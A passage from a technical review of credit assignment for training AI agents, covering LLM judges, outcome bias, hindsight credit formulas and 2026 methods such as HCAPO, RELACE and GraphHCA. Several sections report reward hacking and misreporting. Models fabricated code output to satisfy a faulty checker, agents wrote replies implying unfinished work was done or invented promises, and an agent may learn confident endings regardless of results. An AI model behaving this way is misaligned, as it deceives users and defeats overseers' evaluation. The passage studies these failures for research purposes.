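But differences in perspective may not explain all of the disagreement. In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guidance about which strategies were acceptable, and one expert may have a lower threshold for calling something a failure. Three people who saw a run the same way but differed in strictness would also produce many steps that only one of them marked. Some marks may just be mistakes. The experts behind Who&When discussed their uncertain cases until they agreed, which gives each log a single label but doesn't show how close the decision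 was.

Other data also suggest that naming a single cause is often too simple. Naagarajan and Streif cite TRAIL, a collection of 143 real agent runs that average four marked errors each, with more than one error in 81% of them. The share of failures with a step that replay can confirm ranged from 0% to 87% across the benchmarks and agents they studied. For one coding agent, the share was 8% under one definition of an unrecoverable state and 52% under another.

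Therefore, In and colleagues ask a model several times which step is to blame and rank the steps by how often it picks them. They compare this ranking with one based on how many experts marked each step. The score is highest when the steps marked by the most experts come first, and a perfect ranking gets 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs of the hand-designed system and 0.79 on runs of automatically assembled teams, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies raised the scores to as much as 0.50 and 0.82.

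According to In and colleagues, earlier studies found poor performance because of how they built their benchmarks, and the models are capable enough. Their results don't establish this, because they used newer models and a more forgiving score than the original Who&When study, and newer models also do much better on Who&When's single labels. A fairer conclusion is that the old models and the old labels both contributed to the poor performance.

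An agent developer can still use a ranking of steps by how many experts marked them. If all three experts mark a step, it probably needs fixing, and if only one does, the developer may want to read that expert's explanation first. A training method that needs exactly one step to blame for each failure can't use that distinction.

### Flawed steps in runs that end well

Judges can also excuse a flawed step because the run succeeded. Plaum and colleagues found that doctors' approval of poor chest-pain care tripled when the patient did well. Benchmarks such as Who&When can't detect this mistake because they contain only failed runs.

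Fallacy oversight is a related error in which a language model judging an answer ignores bad reasoning because the final answer is right. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes it among 12 biases in a test suite called CALM. The paper's example is an answer that says 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is correct, but the same reasoning would make 3.1 larger than 3.81. The test uses 500 questions from mathematics and science, each with two answers for the judge to compare.

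Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran nine of the CALM tests in October 2026. For fallacy oversight, they start with two answers that both reach the right result, one clearer than the other. They then make the reasoning in the clearer answer faulty and check whether the judge switches to the other one. Their score is the share of verdicts that stay the same after this edit, minus the share that change when the judge gets the original prompt again. A judge that keeps its choice in 20% of cases and changes 2% of its verdicts on a repeat would score 18%.

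Besides ordinary language models, Lukassen and colleagues tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. When the reasoning was faulty, the median decision model lowered its probability for that answer by 83 percentage points, close to the largest drop possible. This suggests that a correct final answer did little to hide the bad reasoning.

This is only partly reassuring. The judge sees a sound answer next to the flawed one, and the contrast may make the error easy to see. Someone judging an agent's run usually has only that run. Both answers also reach the right result, so the test never pairs the same bad reasoning with a wrong result. It can therefore show that a judge misses flaws, but not that the right result is why the judge misses them.

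### What raw detection rates hide

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests judges on complete runs from a simulated customer-support desk. A script first handles every request correctly. Mohammadi then inserts one fault into a correct run and replays the rest so that every tool response is genuine. The fault might be a refund without the required eligibility check, a refund of the wrong amount, or an invented promise in the reply. Each faulty run therefore has a clean original that differs only by the fault and its effects, a control that most such tests lack.

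The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones. In 175 of the faulty runs, the customer still gets the right refund or referral. In the other 125, the fault leads to a wrong result. The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged, result still right | Faulty runs flagged, result wrong | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
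|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, sees only request and reply | 45% | 84% | 33% | 16 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B, checks every step | 77% | 98% | 0% | 83 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checks every step | 98% | 100% | 100% | −1 point |

The 8B judge has the best detection rates but is useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Mistral Small 24B had the same problem in the τ-bench study, where it called 99% of all runs failures. Both judges would look nearly perfect on a test set that contained only faulty runs.

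The judge that sees only the request and the reply can't detect four of the six fault types, because they don't change the reply and the judge reads the same text as for the clean original. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. The differences came from the kind of customer request. For instance, the judge objected to 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, so any fault Mohammadi inserted into such runs appeared easy to detect. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, the rates for the same four types fell to between 20% and 26%, although the judge's input hadn't changed.

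This judge flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the result and 45% of those that left it right. After subtracting the rates at which it flagged the clean originals, its detection rates were 39 and 5 points, a gap of similar size. All of that remaining gap comes from the two fault types that change the reply. One of them, stopping early, always spoils the result, and the other, an invented promise, never does. The gap may therefore reflect how visible the two faults are rather than leniency towards good results.

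One fault type comes closer to an outcome-swap test. In 50 runs, the agent issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible. The refund happens to be correct in the half where the customer is due the full price, but it is too large in the other half, where a restocking fee applies. The 14B judge that checked every step flagged all 50 runs, so a good result didn't lead it to overlook the missing check. Its yes-or-no verdicts can't show whether it considered the overpayments worse.

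The instructions affected which faults the model flagged. When Mohammadi showed the 14B model every step but told it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to, it still flagged all 100 refunds that were unchecked or for the wrong amount. It flagged only 32 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the policy for an invented product code, and 6 of 50 in which the agent used the wrong tool. Neither fault affected the customer, so a judge told to focus on the reply had some reason to ignore them. A developer who wants to train an agent out of such habits would need to ask the judge about the steps.

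Even the judge that checked every step caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises in the final message. In one run, the final message said that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but the log showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and called the run clean with 92% confidence. A judge that tended to blame the last step should have done better on this fault than on the others.

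Inserted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs. The same model, judging every step, caught only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order, stopped too early, and written a reply that implied the problem was solved. This fits the idea that an apparently good ending hides a missing step, but a model may also have trouble noticing the kind of mistake it makes.

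## What conditioning on the result does to credit

Even if a judge scores each run only by its result, training over thousands of runs will still favour tool A. Only some unfair scores cancel out this way, and simple arithmetic is enough to tell which.

### The policy gradient and the advantage

Most of these training methods change the model's weights in the direction that raises the agent's average result, J, the fastest. This direction is the policy gradient:

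∇J = average over runs of the sum over steps of Adv(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely in state s. The advantage, Adv(s, a), determines how strongly to make that change, and a negative advantage reverses it. It measures how much better the action is, on average, than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state:

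Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the average result after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average result from state s when the agent chooses as it usually does.

In the two-tool example, suppose a success counts as +1, a failure counts as −1, and the agent starts by calling A and B equally often. Then Q is 0.8 for A (0.9 − 0.1) and 0.2 for B (0.6 − 0.4), and V is 0.5. The advantage is +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B, so training should shift calls from B to A.

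The agent doesn't know these averages. The simplest method, REINFORCE, subtracts an estimate of V from the result of one run, Z. A call to A then gets +0.5 when it works and −1.5 when it fails. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5 = +0.3, which is correct, although the signal for the unlucky call has the wrong sign.

REINFORCE subtracts a number called a baseline from the reward. This makes the signal less noisy and doesn't change the average update, as long as the baseline is the same for every action. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so raising every action's score by the same amount doesn't change the policy.

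### Credit from the hindsight probability

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the result and work backwards. They use the hindsight probability, h(a | s, Z), which is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given the result Z that followed. The advantage is then an average over runs in which the agent takes a:

Adv(s, a) = average of (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)) × Z

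If the result is equally likely whatever the agent does, h equals π and the action gets no credit.

In the two-tool example, the hindsight probability of A is 0.6 after a success and 0.2 after a failure, the same as the probabilities worked out earlier for a judge who can't see which tool the agent called. A successful call to A gets a credit of (1 − 0.5/0.6) × 1 = +0.17, and a failed one gets (1 − 0.5/0.2) × (−1) = +1.5. Averaged over calls to A, the credit is 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 1.5 = +0.3, which is the true advantage.

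| Call and result | How often the tool gives this result | Result minus V | Hindsight credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A works | 90% | +0.5 | +0.17 |
| A fails | 10% | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| B works | 60% | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| B fails | 40% | −1.5 | −0.375 |

A judge with outcome bias would penalise the failed call to A, but the formula gives it the largest positive credit in the table. This is because A's main benefit is preventing failures, and prevented failures don't appear in any run. With the agent's usual mix of tools, 25 of 100 calls fail, compared with 10 of 100 if it always calls A. The formula divides the credit for the 15 prevented failures among the 10 that still occur, which gives 1.5 each. It also divides the credit for the 15 extra successes among all 90 of A's successes, which gives 0.17 each.

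So the +1.5 doesn't mean that this particular failure was good, and it depends on how the developer scores results. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the failed call gets no credit, and the whole advantage comes from the successful calls.

With results of +1 and −1, though, the hindsight credit always has the right sign. An action that makes success more likely than usual must make failure less likely than usual, so it gets positive credit either way. In the table, the credit is positive for every call to A and negative for every call to B, while the ordinary signal can be positive or negative for either action, depending on luck. The hindsight credit is also less noisy here, with a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.6 for A, and 0.06 instead of 0.98 for B.

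All of this assumes that h is accurate. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the formula doesn't bias the policy gradient when it is. When h is small, errors in it can change the credit a lot. If the estimate for A after a failure is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the credit for that failure rises from +1.5 to +4, and A's average credit rises from +0.3 to +0.55. If the estimate equals the policy's own probability for each action, every action gets zero credit and the agent learns nothing.

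The formula also requires that the action can lead to every possible result. Suppose A never fails and B works 60% of the time. A's true advantage is 0.4, but the formula gives only 0.2, because the other half of the credit would come from failures of A, which never occur. If A fails once in 1,000 calls, the average is right again, but that one failure carries a credit of about +200, and training might run for a long time before it occurs.

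Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea on small artificial tasks. In one, the agent chose between two actions whose noisy rewards overlapped, and the hindsight method learned faster than an ordinary policy gradient. In another, the first choice determined the final reward, but the agent received random rewards in between. The return-based formula did no better than the ordinary method on this task, because it had to learn how the noise affected the total return. A related formula, which uses the states the agent reached later instead of the return, handled the noise best.

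A language-model agent can write so many different actions that estimating h for each is hard. Tan and colleagues approximate h by showing the model the successful outcome. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to replace h with estimates of how likely success is from each state.

### Which distortions survive averaging

Take a judge whose score for an action mixes the action's expected result, p, with luck:

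score = p + k(Z − p)

The judge ignores luck if k is 0, repeats the result if k is 1, and exaggerates it if k is larger. With k at 2, a call to A scores 1.2 when it works and −2.8 when it fails. The penalty for an unlucky call is harsh, but the average score is 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.8, which is A's expected result. Z − p averages zero for every action, so this kind of outcome bias adds only noise, whatever k is.

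Noise still increases the number of runs required. For the gap between A's and B's average scores to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 15 calls to each tool when k is 1 and about 59 when k is 2, and the number grows with the square of k. An agent that consults a memory of five similar cases will therefore often get the wrong answer.

People sometimes react more strongly to bad luck than to good luck. The Dutch doctors' approval of good care for abdominal pain, for example, fell far more after a bad result than it rose after a good one. Suppose a judge reports each result accurately but subtracts a further k whenever the agent loses. The agent can take a sure 1 or a gamble that pays +3 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. The gamble is better, because it is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 on average. But the judge's average score for it is 1.4 − 0.4k, which falls below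 1 once k exceeds 1. More runs can't fix this, because they bring the agent's estimate closer to 1.4 − 0.4k, not to 1.4.

The average penalty is k times the probability of losing, so it can reverse a ranking only if the better action loses more often. For the two tools, it strengthens the correct preference, since A scores 0.8 − 0.1k and B scores 0.2 − 0.4k. Reversals are most likely to affect agents that should sometimes try a long shot, such as searching an archive that is usually useless but occasionally settles the question. If a developer minds losses more than the reward implies, the penalty would be reasonable, but it would be better to include it in the reward than to let its size vary from one judgment to the next.

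A coarse scale can have the same effect even if the judge is unbiased. The phone agent's judge, for example, has only three possible scores. If such a judge scored wins +1 and losses −1, the gamble would average 0.2 and the sure payment 1, because a win of 3 would get the same score as a win of 1.

Averaging over many runs doesn't correct blame on the wrong step either. Suppose the agent that opens last year's spreadsheet by mistake does so in half of its runs and can't tell which file it has. The chance of a correct report is again 80% with the right file and 20% with the wrong one. A judge gives −1 to the last step of every failed run, which is sending the report, and 0 to every other step. Opening either file always scores 0, so the agent will keep failing half the time however long it trains.

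Using no judge would work better here. If every step received the run's result (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the average of 0.5, opening the right file would average +0.3 and opening the wrong one −0.3. The judge's misplaced blame can also teach the agent a new, unhelpful habit. Sending the report averages −0.5 under this judge, so if the agent can end the run without penalty by asking the user to check the report, it will learn to ask every time.

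A judge that is only sometimes wrong does less damage. If it blames opening the wrong file for half of the failures that follow, and never blames opening the right one, opening the wrong file gets an average credit of −0.4. That is half the signal from a judge that always finds the error, but it has the right sign. A judge with mediocre accuracy can therefore still be useful for training if it doesn't consistently miss the same bad step.

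### What happens in training with faulty rewards

Researchers have studied the same problem in models that train on mathematics and code, where an automatic checker sometimes accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 such studies. If the errors are random, the average learning signal shrinks by a factor called Youden's index:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

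According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors slow learning when the index J is positive, stop it when J is zero, and reverse it when J is negative. This J is unrelated to the average result above.

The result of a run works like such a checker if the "right answer" is choosing the better tool, A. It rejects 10% of calls to A, because they fail, and accepts 60% of calls to B, because they work. The index is 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, which equals A's lead over B in success rate. Luck cuts the signal to 30% of what a perfect judge of the choice would give, but the agent still learns to call A.

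Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives an index of 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although the index was still positive at 0.4. So the theory predicts the direction of the average update better than whether a training run will succeed.

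Checker errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous than random ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums with decimal numbers and put faults in the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The initial error rate didn't predict which of these would happen.

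Bad luck with tool A is close to the random case, because the agent can't control its luck. But the agent can influence how a run appears to end, because it often writes the ending itself. If a judge gives higher scores to every step of a run that ends with a confident message, the agent can learn to write confident messages whether or not the export worked. This risk is plausible, since even the judge that checked every step in the customer-support test missed most of the invented promises.

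The training method can also create bias. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained with GRPO to predict the probability of chance events became highly overconfident, while two other common methods, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated forecasts. The reward for each forecast was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The study attributes the overconfidence to a step in the usual form of GRPO that divides the signals in each group of attempts by their standard deviation.

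If an event has a 70% chance and a group of forecasts are all close to 70%, raising a forecast by one point adds about 0.014 to its score when the event happens, and lowering it by one point adds about 0.033 when it doesn't. These effects balance on average, since 70% of 0.014 is about the same as 30% of 0.033. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes the two corrections equal in size. The upward correction happens more often, so the forecasts drift towards 100% and the model learns to treat the likelier result as certain.

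### When a baseline may use later information

A judge who knows the result may also know how lucky the agent was, and could use that to make the score fairer. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) works out when this is safe. In its example, Alice plays soccer with children she has never met. She makes mistakes, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Alice had expected a 50% chance of winning, so an ordinary policy gradient would reinforce everything she did, including the mistakes. If the baseline includes Megan's skill, the win is expected, and Alice's moves get almost no credit.

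The baseline can fairly include Megan's skill because nothing Alice did could have affected it. Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline may use any later information that is independent of the action, given the state. The baseline then subtracts the same amount from every action, just as V does, so the average update stays the same. They also prove that the advantage estimate is never noisier than with the ordinary baseline, and it can be much less noisy.

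Suppose the website is down in 10% of runs, regardless of which tool the agent calls, and both tools fail when it is down. When the site is up, A always works and B works two times in three. The overall success rates are still 90% and 60%. If the log records whether the site was up, the baseline can be the average result for that condition. That average is 2/3 when the site is up (halfway between 1 for A and 1/3 for B) and −1 when it is down.

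A call to A now gets +1/3 when the site is up and 0 when it is down. The average is 0.9 × 1/3 = +0.3, as before. The same unlucky call to A therefore gets −1.5 from the ordinary baseline, +1.5 from the hindsight formula and 0 from the baseline that knows about the outage. All three methods average to A's true advantage, but only the last would look sensible to somebody reading the log.

The independence condition is easy to break. If the baseline uses the result itself, subtracting it cancels the result and leaves every action with zero credit. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent behaves as if chance decided everything.

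A less obvious leak can reverse the ranking. Suppose a success scores +1 and any failure scores −1. Tool A crashes the website in 10% of its calls and otherwise always works, while tool B never crashes it and works 95% of the time, so B is better. A judge who treats every crash as bad luck uses a baseline of −1 for crashes and about 0.95 for all other runs. After subtracting the baseline, A gets 0 for each crash and +0.05 for each success, so it averages about +0.05, while B averages about −0.05. Training will favour A because the baseline removes the penalty for the crashes A caused.

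The phone agent's developers could run into this problem when they excuse runs with technical faults. A network fault is usually independent of what the agent tapped, but an app crash may not be. If the agent's taps caused the crash, excusing the run would hide the mistake.

Mesnard and colleagues train one network to summarise the later part of the run and another to predict the agent's action from that summary. If the prediction is better than one based on the current state alone, the summary contains information about the action, which training penalises. The method therefore doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about what the agent could have caused. A language model that judges a transcript usually has no such check and has to decide whether a fault was bad luck.

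If the later information does depend on the action, the baseline needs a correction. Mesnard and colleagues multiply the baseline by the policy's probability of the action, divided by the action's probability given the later information. When the later information is the result itself, this gives exactly the formula of Harutyunyan and colleagues. The correction removes the bias but can add noise, as with the credit of +200 for one rare failure.

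Mesnard and colleagues demonstrated the benefit in a small grid world. An agent can pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second, and, if it has the key, open a door in the third for 1 point. In each run, the apples are randomly worth either 1 point each or 10 points each. An agent that collects them all earns 10 or 100 points before it reaches the door, and an ordinary baseline would be 55, the average.

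| | Valuable apples | Cheap apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signal, with key and door | +46 | −44 |
| Ordinary signal, without them | +45 | −45 |
| Signal with the apples' value in the baseline, with key and door | +1 | +1 |
| Signal with the apples' value in the baseline, without them | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary signal reinforces forgetting the key in a lucky run far more than taking it in an unlucky one. Taking the key still comes out 1 point ahead on average, but a standard method needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. The method with the hindsight baseline learned the task much sooner. It also did better than the hindsight-probability methods, which Mesnard and colleagues think did worse because their estimates of h were inaccurate.

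However, in a different task where chance played very little part, the method did worse than the ordinary baseline. The summary wasn't fully independent of the action, so the agent treated some effects of its own choices as chance.

### Why imitating successful runs copies lucky gambles

Developers can also train an agent without scoring any steps, by running it many times and training the model to imitate only the runs that succeed. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train language-model agents. This method discards many useful steps, since a manual check of 20 runs found that no more than 24% of the steps in unsuccessful runs were mistakes. It also trains the model to imitate any bad decisions in the successful runs.

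In the two-tool example, 60% of the successful runs used A and 40% used B. These are the hindsight probabilities after a success. An agent that imitates the successful runs will choose the tools in these proportions, which raises its success rate from 75% to 78%. Imitating the lucky calls to B slows the agent's improvement but doesn't make the agent worse. If the developer repeats the process with fresh runs each time, the agent will call A about 98% of the time after ten rounds.

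In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that this holds generally. If the developer cares only about the success rate and the agent imitates the successful runs exactly, the success rate never falls, but it may hardly rise. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. Imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is only 1% of the possible gain. The proof covers exact imitation, so a model that learns from only a few runs could still get worse.

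The guarantee no longer holds when results differ in size and the developer keeps only runs whose results exceed some threshold. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays +3 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The gamble's expected value is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6. A developer who keeps the best 5% of runs will keep only winning gambles. After one round of imitating those runs, the agent always gambles, and its average result falls from 0.2 to −0.6. Discarding the losses has made the agent too reckless, the opposite of the excessive caution produced by the judge who over-penalised them.

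Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same problem in Decision Transformers, models that learn to predict which action came before a given total reward. A developer asks for a high reward, and the model produces the actions that usually went with it. In their simplest test, the training data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. The third also gives random rewards, but never exactly 1.

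Among the runs that earned a reward of 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble, which loses on average. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies those proportions and earns 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17 on average, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data from the same source won't help, because the proportions stay the same. New runs generated by the model would help in this case. The safe action earns 1 twice as often as the gamble, so the gamble's share of the runs that earned 1 would fall from a third to a fifth in the next round.

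A high bar for success can help an agent learn. Russo simulated a choice between 100 options, of which 99 had volatile payoffs averaging 0.5 and one reliably paid about 0.9. The agent found the reliable option faster when it kept only runs above a moderately high threshold than when it used a faithful measure of success. But when the threshold was too high, the volatile options cleared it more often and the agent got worse.

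Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a run reached it tells us nothing about chance events in the environment. They propose grouping runs by what the agent did, rather than by chance outcomes, and labeling each run with its group's average reward. In the gambling test, every run that took the losing gamble would be labeled −2.5, including the ones that won. A model asked for a reward of 1 would then imitate only the safe action.

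A label for imitation may reveal the action but must not contain luck, which is the reverse of the rule for baselines. In the gambling test, the new labels raised the average reward from about 0 to the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, they raised the win rate from 57% to 81%. However, the method has to learn to predict what the environment will do next, and Paster and colleagues warn that it may fail where those predictions are poor. It would probably be hard to use for an agent on the open web.

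## Training methods that score an agent's steps after the result

Several training methods from 2026 use the result of a run to score its individual steps. Most keep the GRPO signal, which compares the run's result with the average of its group, and add a signal for each step. HCAPO and RELACE take the step signal from a language model's probabilities. GraphHCA and ECPO calculate it from other attempts at the same task. Other methods ask a model judge for written verdicts.

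HCAPO, RELACE, GraphHCA and ECPO all use two benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as cooling a potato and putting it on the dining table, with at most 50 steps per run. In WebShop, the agent has 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches an instruction, in a simulated store with over 1.1 million products. The agents are Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which usually attempt each task eight times and receive a success or failure signal at the end. All four papers compare their results with GiGPO, a 2025 method that finds situations that occurred in several attempts and compares what followed each action taken there.

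### HCAPO: rereading the run with a success in the prompt

After a run, HCAPO puts the successful final state into the model's prompt and computes the probability the model now assigns to each action the agent took. Tan and colleagues report that this step takes only about 8% of the training time, because the model doesn't generate any new text.

HCAPO divides each action's likelihood by the average likelihood in the same run and limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. It reduces the run's reward by 5% for every step still to come, then multiplies the result by this ratio. It then rescales the product by the group's mean and standard deviation and adds it to the GRPO signal. In successful runs, HCAPO sets negative step scores to zero.

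In a failed run the reward is zero, so multiplying it by the hindsight ratio always gives zero. The ratio therefore can't distinguish an unlucky call to A from a real mistake. *TRCA* (2026), which proposes a different method, notes that hindsight methods may depend on successes that are scarce early in training.

For successful runs, the theory requires the ratio of an action's hindsight probability to its probability under the policy. In the two-tool example, the policy calls both tools equally often, so this ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for A and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for B.

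HCAPO's denominator is instead an average of hindsight probabilities over different actions in different situations, all with the same result. Tan and colleagues argue that averaging the hindsight probability over all possible results gives the policy's own probability, but this is true for one action in one situation, not for the average HCAPO uses. Suppose a successful run consists of calling A and then clicking the only download button. Even if the hindsight probabilities were exactly right, at 60% and 100%, their average would be 80%, and the ratios would be 0.75 for the call and 1.25 for the click. The click's ratio should be 1 because the agent had no alternative, yet the click gets more credit than the call, which was the choice that mattered. HCAPO also takes the fifth root of the likelihoods before averaging them, which narrows the ratios to 0.95 and 1.05 but leaves them in the wrong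 order.

The likelihood may not be a hindsight probability either. The model has no count of successful runs, so it has to estimate what a successful agent would have done. If it has both tools' records, it might assign A a 95% likelihood after a success, even though 40% of the successful runs used B. That would be a poor hindsight probability but possibly a better training signal, because the model would in effect be rating the decision, and a lucky call to B would get less credit.

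The model can also give low scores to steps that success depends on. In ALFWorld, Tan and colleagues found that it readily scored cleaning an object as useful but sometimes gave low scores to going to a place or opening something beforehand, which were also necessary. The scores seem to reflect a run's most noticeable steps more than how often each step appears in successful runs. Their optional fix averages each step's credit with the next step's. It raised success on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9% for the 7B model, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% for the 1.5B model.

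Without this fix, HCAPO already beat GRPO with the 7B model by 13.8 percentage points on ALFWorld and 7.7 on WebShop, but it beat GiGPO, which uses no hindsight prompt, by only 0.6 and 1.0 points. When Tan and colleagues raised the weight of the step signal from 0 to 1 in the 1.5B model, success on ALFWorld rose steadily from 72.8% to 87.0%. But a weight of 0 also removes the 5% discount and the extra rescaling, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hindsight ratio, as a comparison with every ratio fixed at 1 would.

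The same problem affects the evidence that HCAPO discourages useless steps. Its WebShop runs became shorter, averaging about 5.8 steps versus 7.8 for GRPO, but the discount alone rewards runs that finish sooner. Tan and colleagues also report that the share of redundant actions fell, defining these as actions with a hindsight likelihood of 0.9 or less. This measure depends on the same score it is supposed to support, and it would also fall if the model just became more confident.

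### RELACE: comparing likelihoods with and without the result

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) corrects HCAPO's denominator. It computes the likelihood of the same action twice, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt that contains the run's final observation. It divides the second likelihood by the first, so an action that was always likely gets no extra credit for being likely in hindsight. It then divides this ratio by the run's average ratio, applies the same limits of 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies the discounted reward by the result. It compares these weighted rewards among actions from matching situations, as GiGPO does with unweighted rewards.

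Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the scores as proxies, not exact hindsight probabilities, and their measurements support this. Correct hindsight probabilities should on average be at least as high as the original ones for the actions the agent took, because knowing the result can only help predict those actions. But over the first 50 training steps on WebShop, the average score was 0.92 with the ordinary prompt and 0.28 when the prompt included the result. The most likely reason is that the second prompt is unfamiliar to the model, a problem that Tan and colleagues also acknowledge. Dividing by the run's average removes the part of the drop that all steps share, but the drop may be larger for some steps than for others.

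The wording of the prompt could cause such differences. The published template replaces the original task with the task of reaching exactly the final observation. If the agent had to cool a potato and put it on the table, the final observation may mention only the potato and the table. Cooling the potato would then seem unnecessary, although the run would have failed without it. The model also has to plan how to reach a known end, which is a different task from estimating what probably happened in a run that ended there.

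With the 1.5B model, RELACE reached 96.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop, about 5.5 points above GiGPO on both. An ablation on WebShop compared several versions:

| Version | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|
| GiGPO, no hindsight weights | 73.8% |
| Hindsight likelihood only, not divided by the original likelihood | 75.8% |
| Ratio applied to the action but not to the actions it competes with | 60.9% |
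| Full RELACE | 79.4% |

The second and fourth rows suggest that the division helps, although the 3.7-point difference isn't large compared with the method's standard deviation of 2.7 points between training runs. The third row shows that a hindsight score can do harm if the comparison isn't consistent.

The ablation doesn't show how much of the gain comes from hindsight, because RELACE also reduces the reward by 40% for each remaining step, compared with 5% in the GiGPO baseline. If two successful runs pass through the same situation and one finishes a step sooner, the action it took there gets 1/0.6 = 1.67 times the credit. This is more than the hindsight weights can change credit, which is by a factor of at most 1.2/0.8 = 1.5.

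### GraphHCA: calculating the ratio from pooled runs

Zhu and colleagues use Bayes' rule instead of asking a model. By this rule, the correct ratio for an action equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance of success before it. For tool A, this gives 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, the same ratio as before.

GraphHCA estimates these chances by combining the eight attempts into one graph, with a single point for each distinct situation. A successful end has the value 1 and a failed end has the value 0. Every other point gets 0.95 times the average value of the points that followed it, weighted by how often the agent went to each. The credit for a step is the logarithm of the value after it minus the logarithm of the value before it. GraphHCA rescales this credit among all steps that left the same situation and adds it to the GRPO signal. Building the graph and computing the credit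 take 0.06% of the time of a training step.

The derivation assumes that an action always has the same effect in the same situation, which is not true of a tool that fails at random. GraphHCA then scores the call by the situation it happened to lead to, so a call to A gets positive credit when it works and negative credit when it fails. The correct ratio for A is 1.2 in both cases.

When an action's effects are random, the logarithm can even make the step credit favour the worse action. Suppose one tool always returns half of a file, from which the agent completes the task 40% of the time. Another tool returns the whole file 70% of the time, which always lets the agent complete the task, and otherwise ends the run in failure. The second tool is better, but its step credit is lower. GraphHCA replaces a value of 0 with 0.01 before taking the logarithm, so the second tool averages 0.3 × ln 0.01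 = −1.38, while the first gets ln 0.4 = −0.92 (ignoring the 0.95 discount). The GRPO signal favours the better tool and would outweigh this error if the agent used both equally often, but the total advantage would be only about half as large as with GRPO alone.

GraphHCA did very well on the existing benchmarks, where actions mostly have predictable effects. The 1.5B model reached 95.7% on ALFWorld and 81.3% on WebShop. On Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes and can't undo a bad push, a model that reads images reached 84.0% with GraphHCA and 79.0% with GiGPO.

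GraphHCA's ablations are also more informative than those for HCAPO and RELACE. In one, Zhu and colleagues changed only how the method values a situation, using the best of what followed instead of the average, and success on ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. Valuing a situation by its best continuation treats a lucky ending as typical, so the drop is evidence that how a method handles luck affects training. Training on the step signal alone reached 92.5% success, and training on the GRPO signal alone reached 71.1%.

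### ECPO: calibrating credit for rare actions

GiGPO can credit an action based on very little evidence. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which eight attempts reach the same situation. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and also succeeds. GiGPO then gives B more credit than it gives A on average, even though only one attempt tried B.

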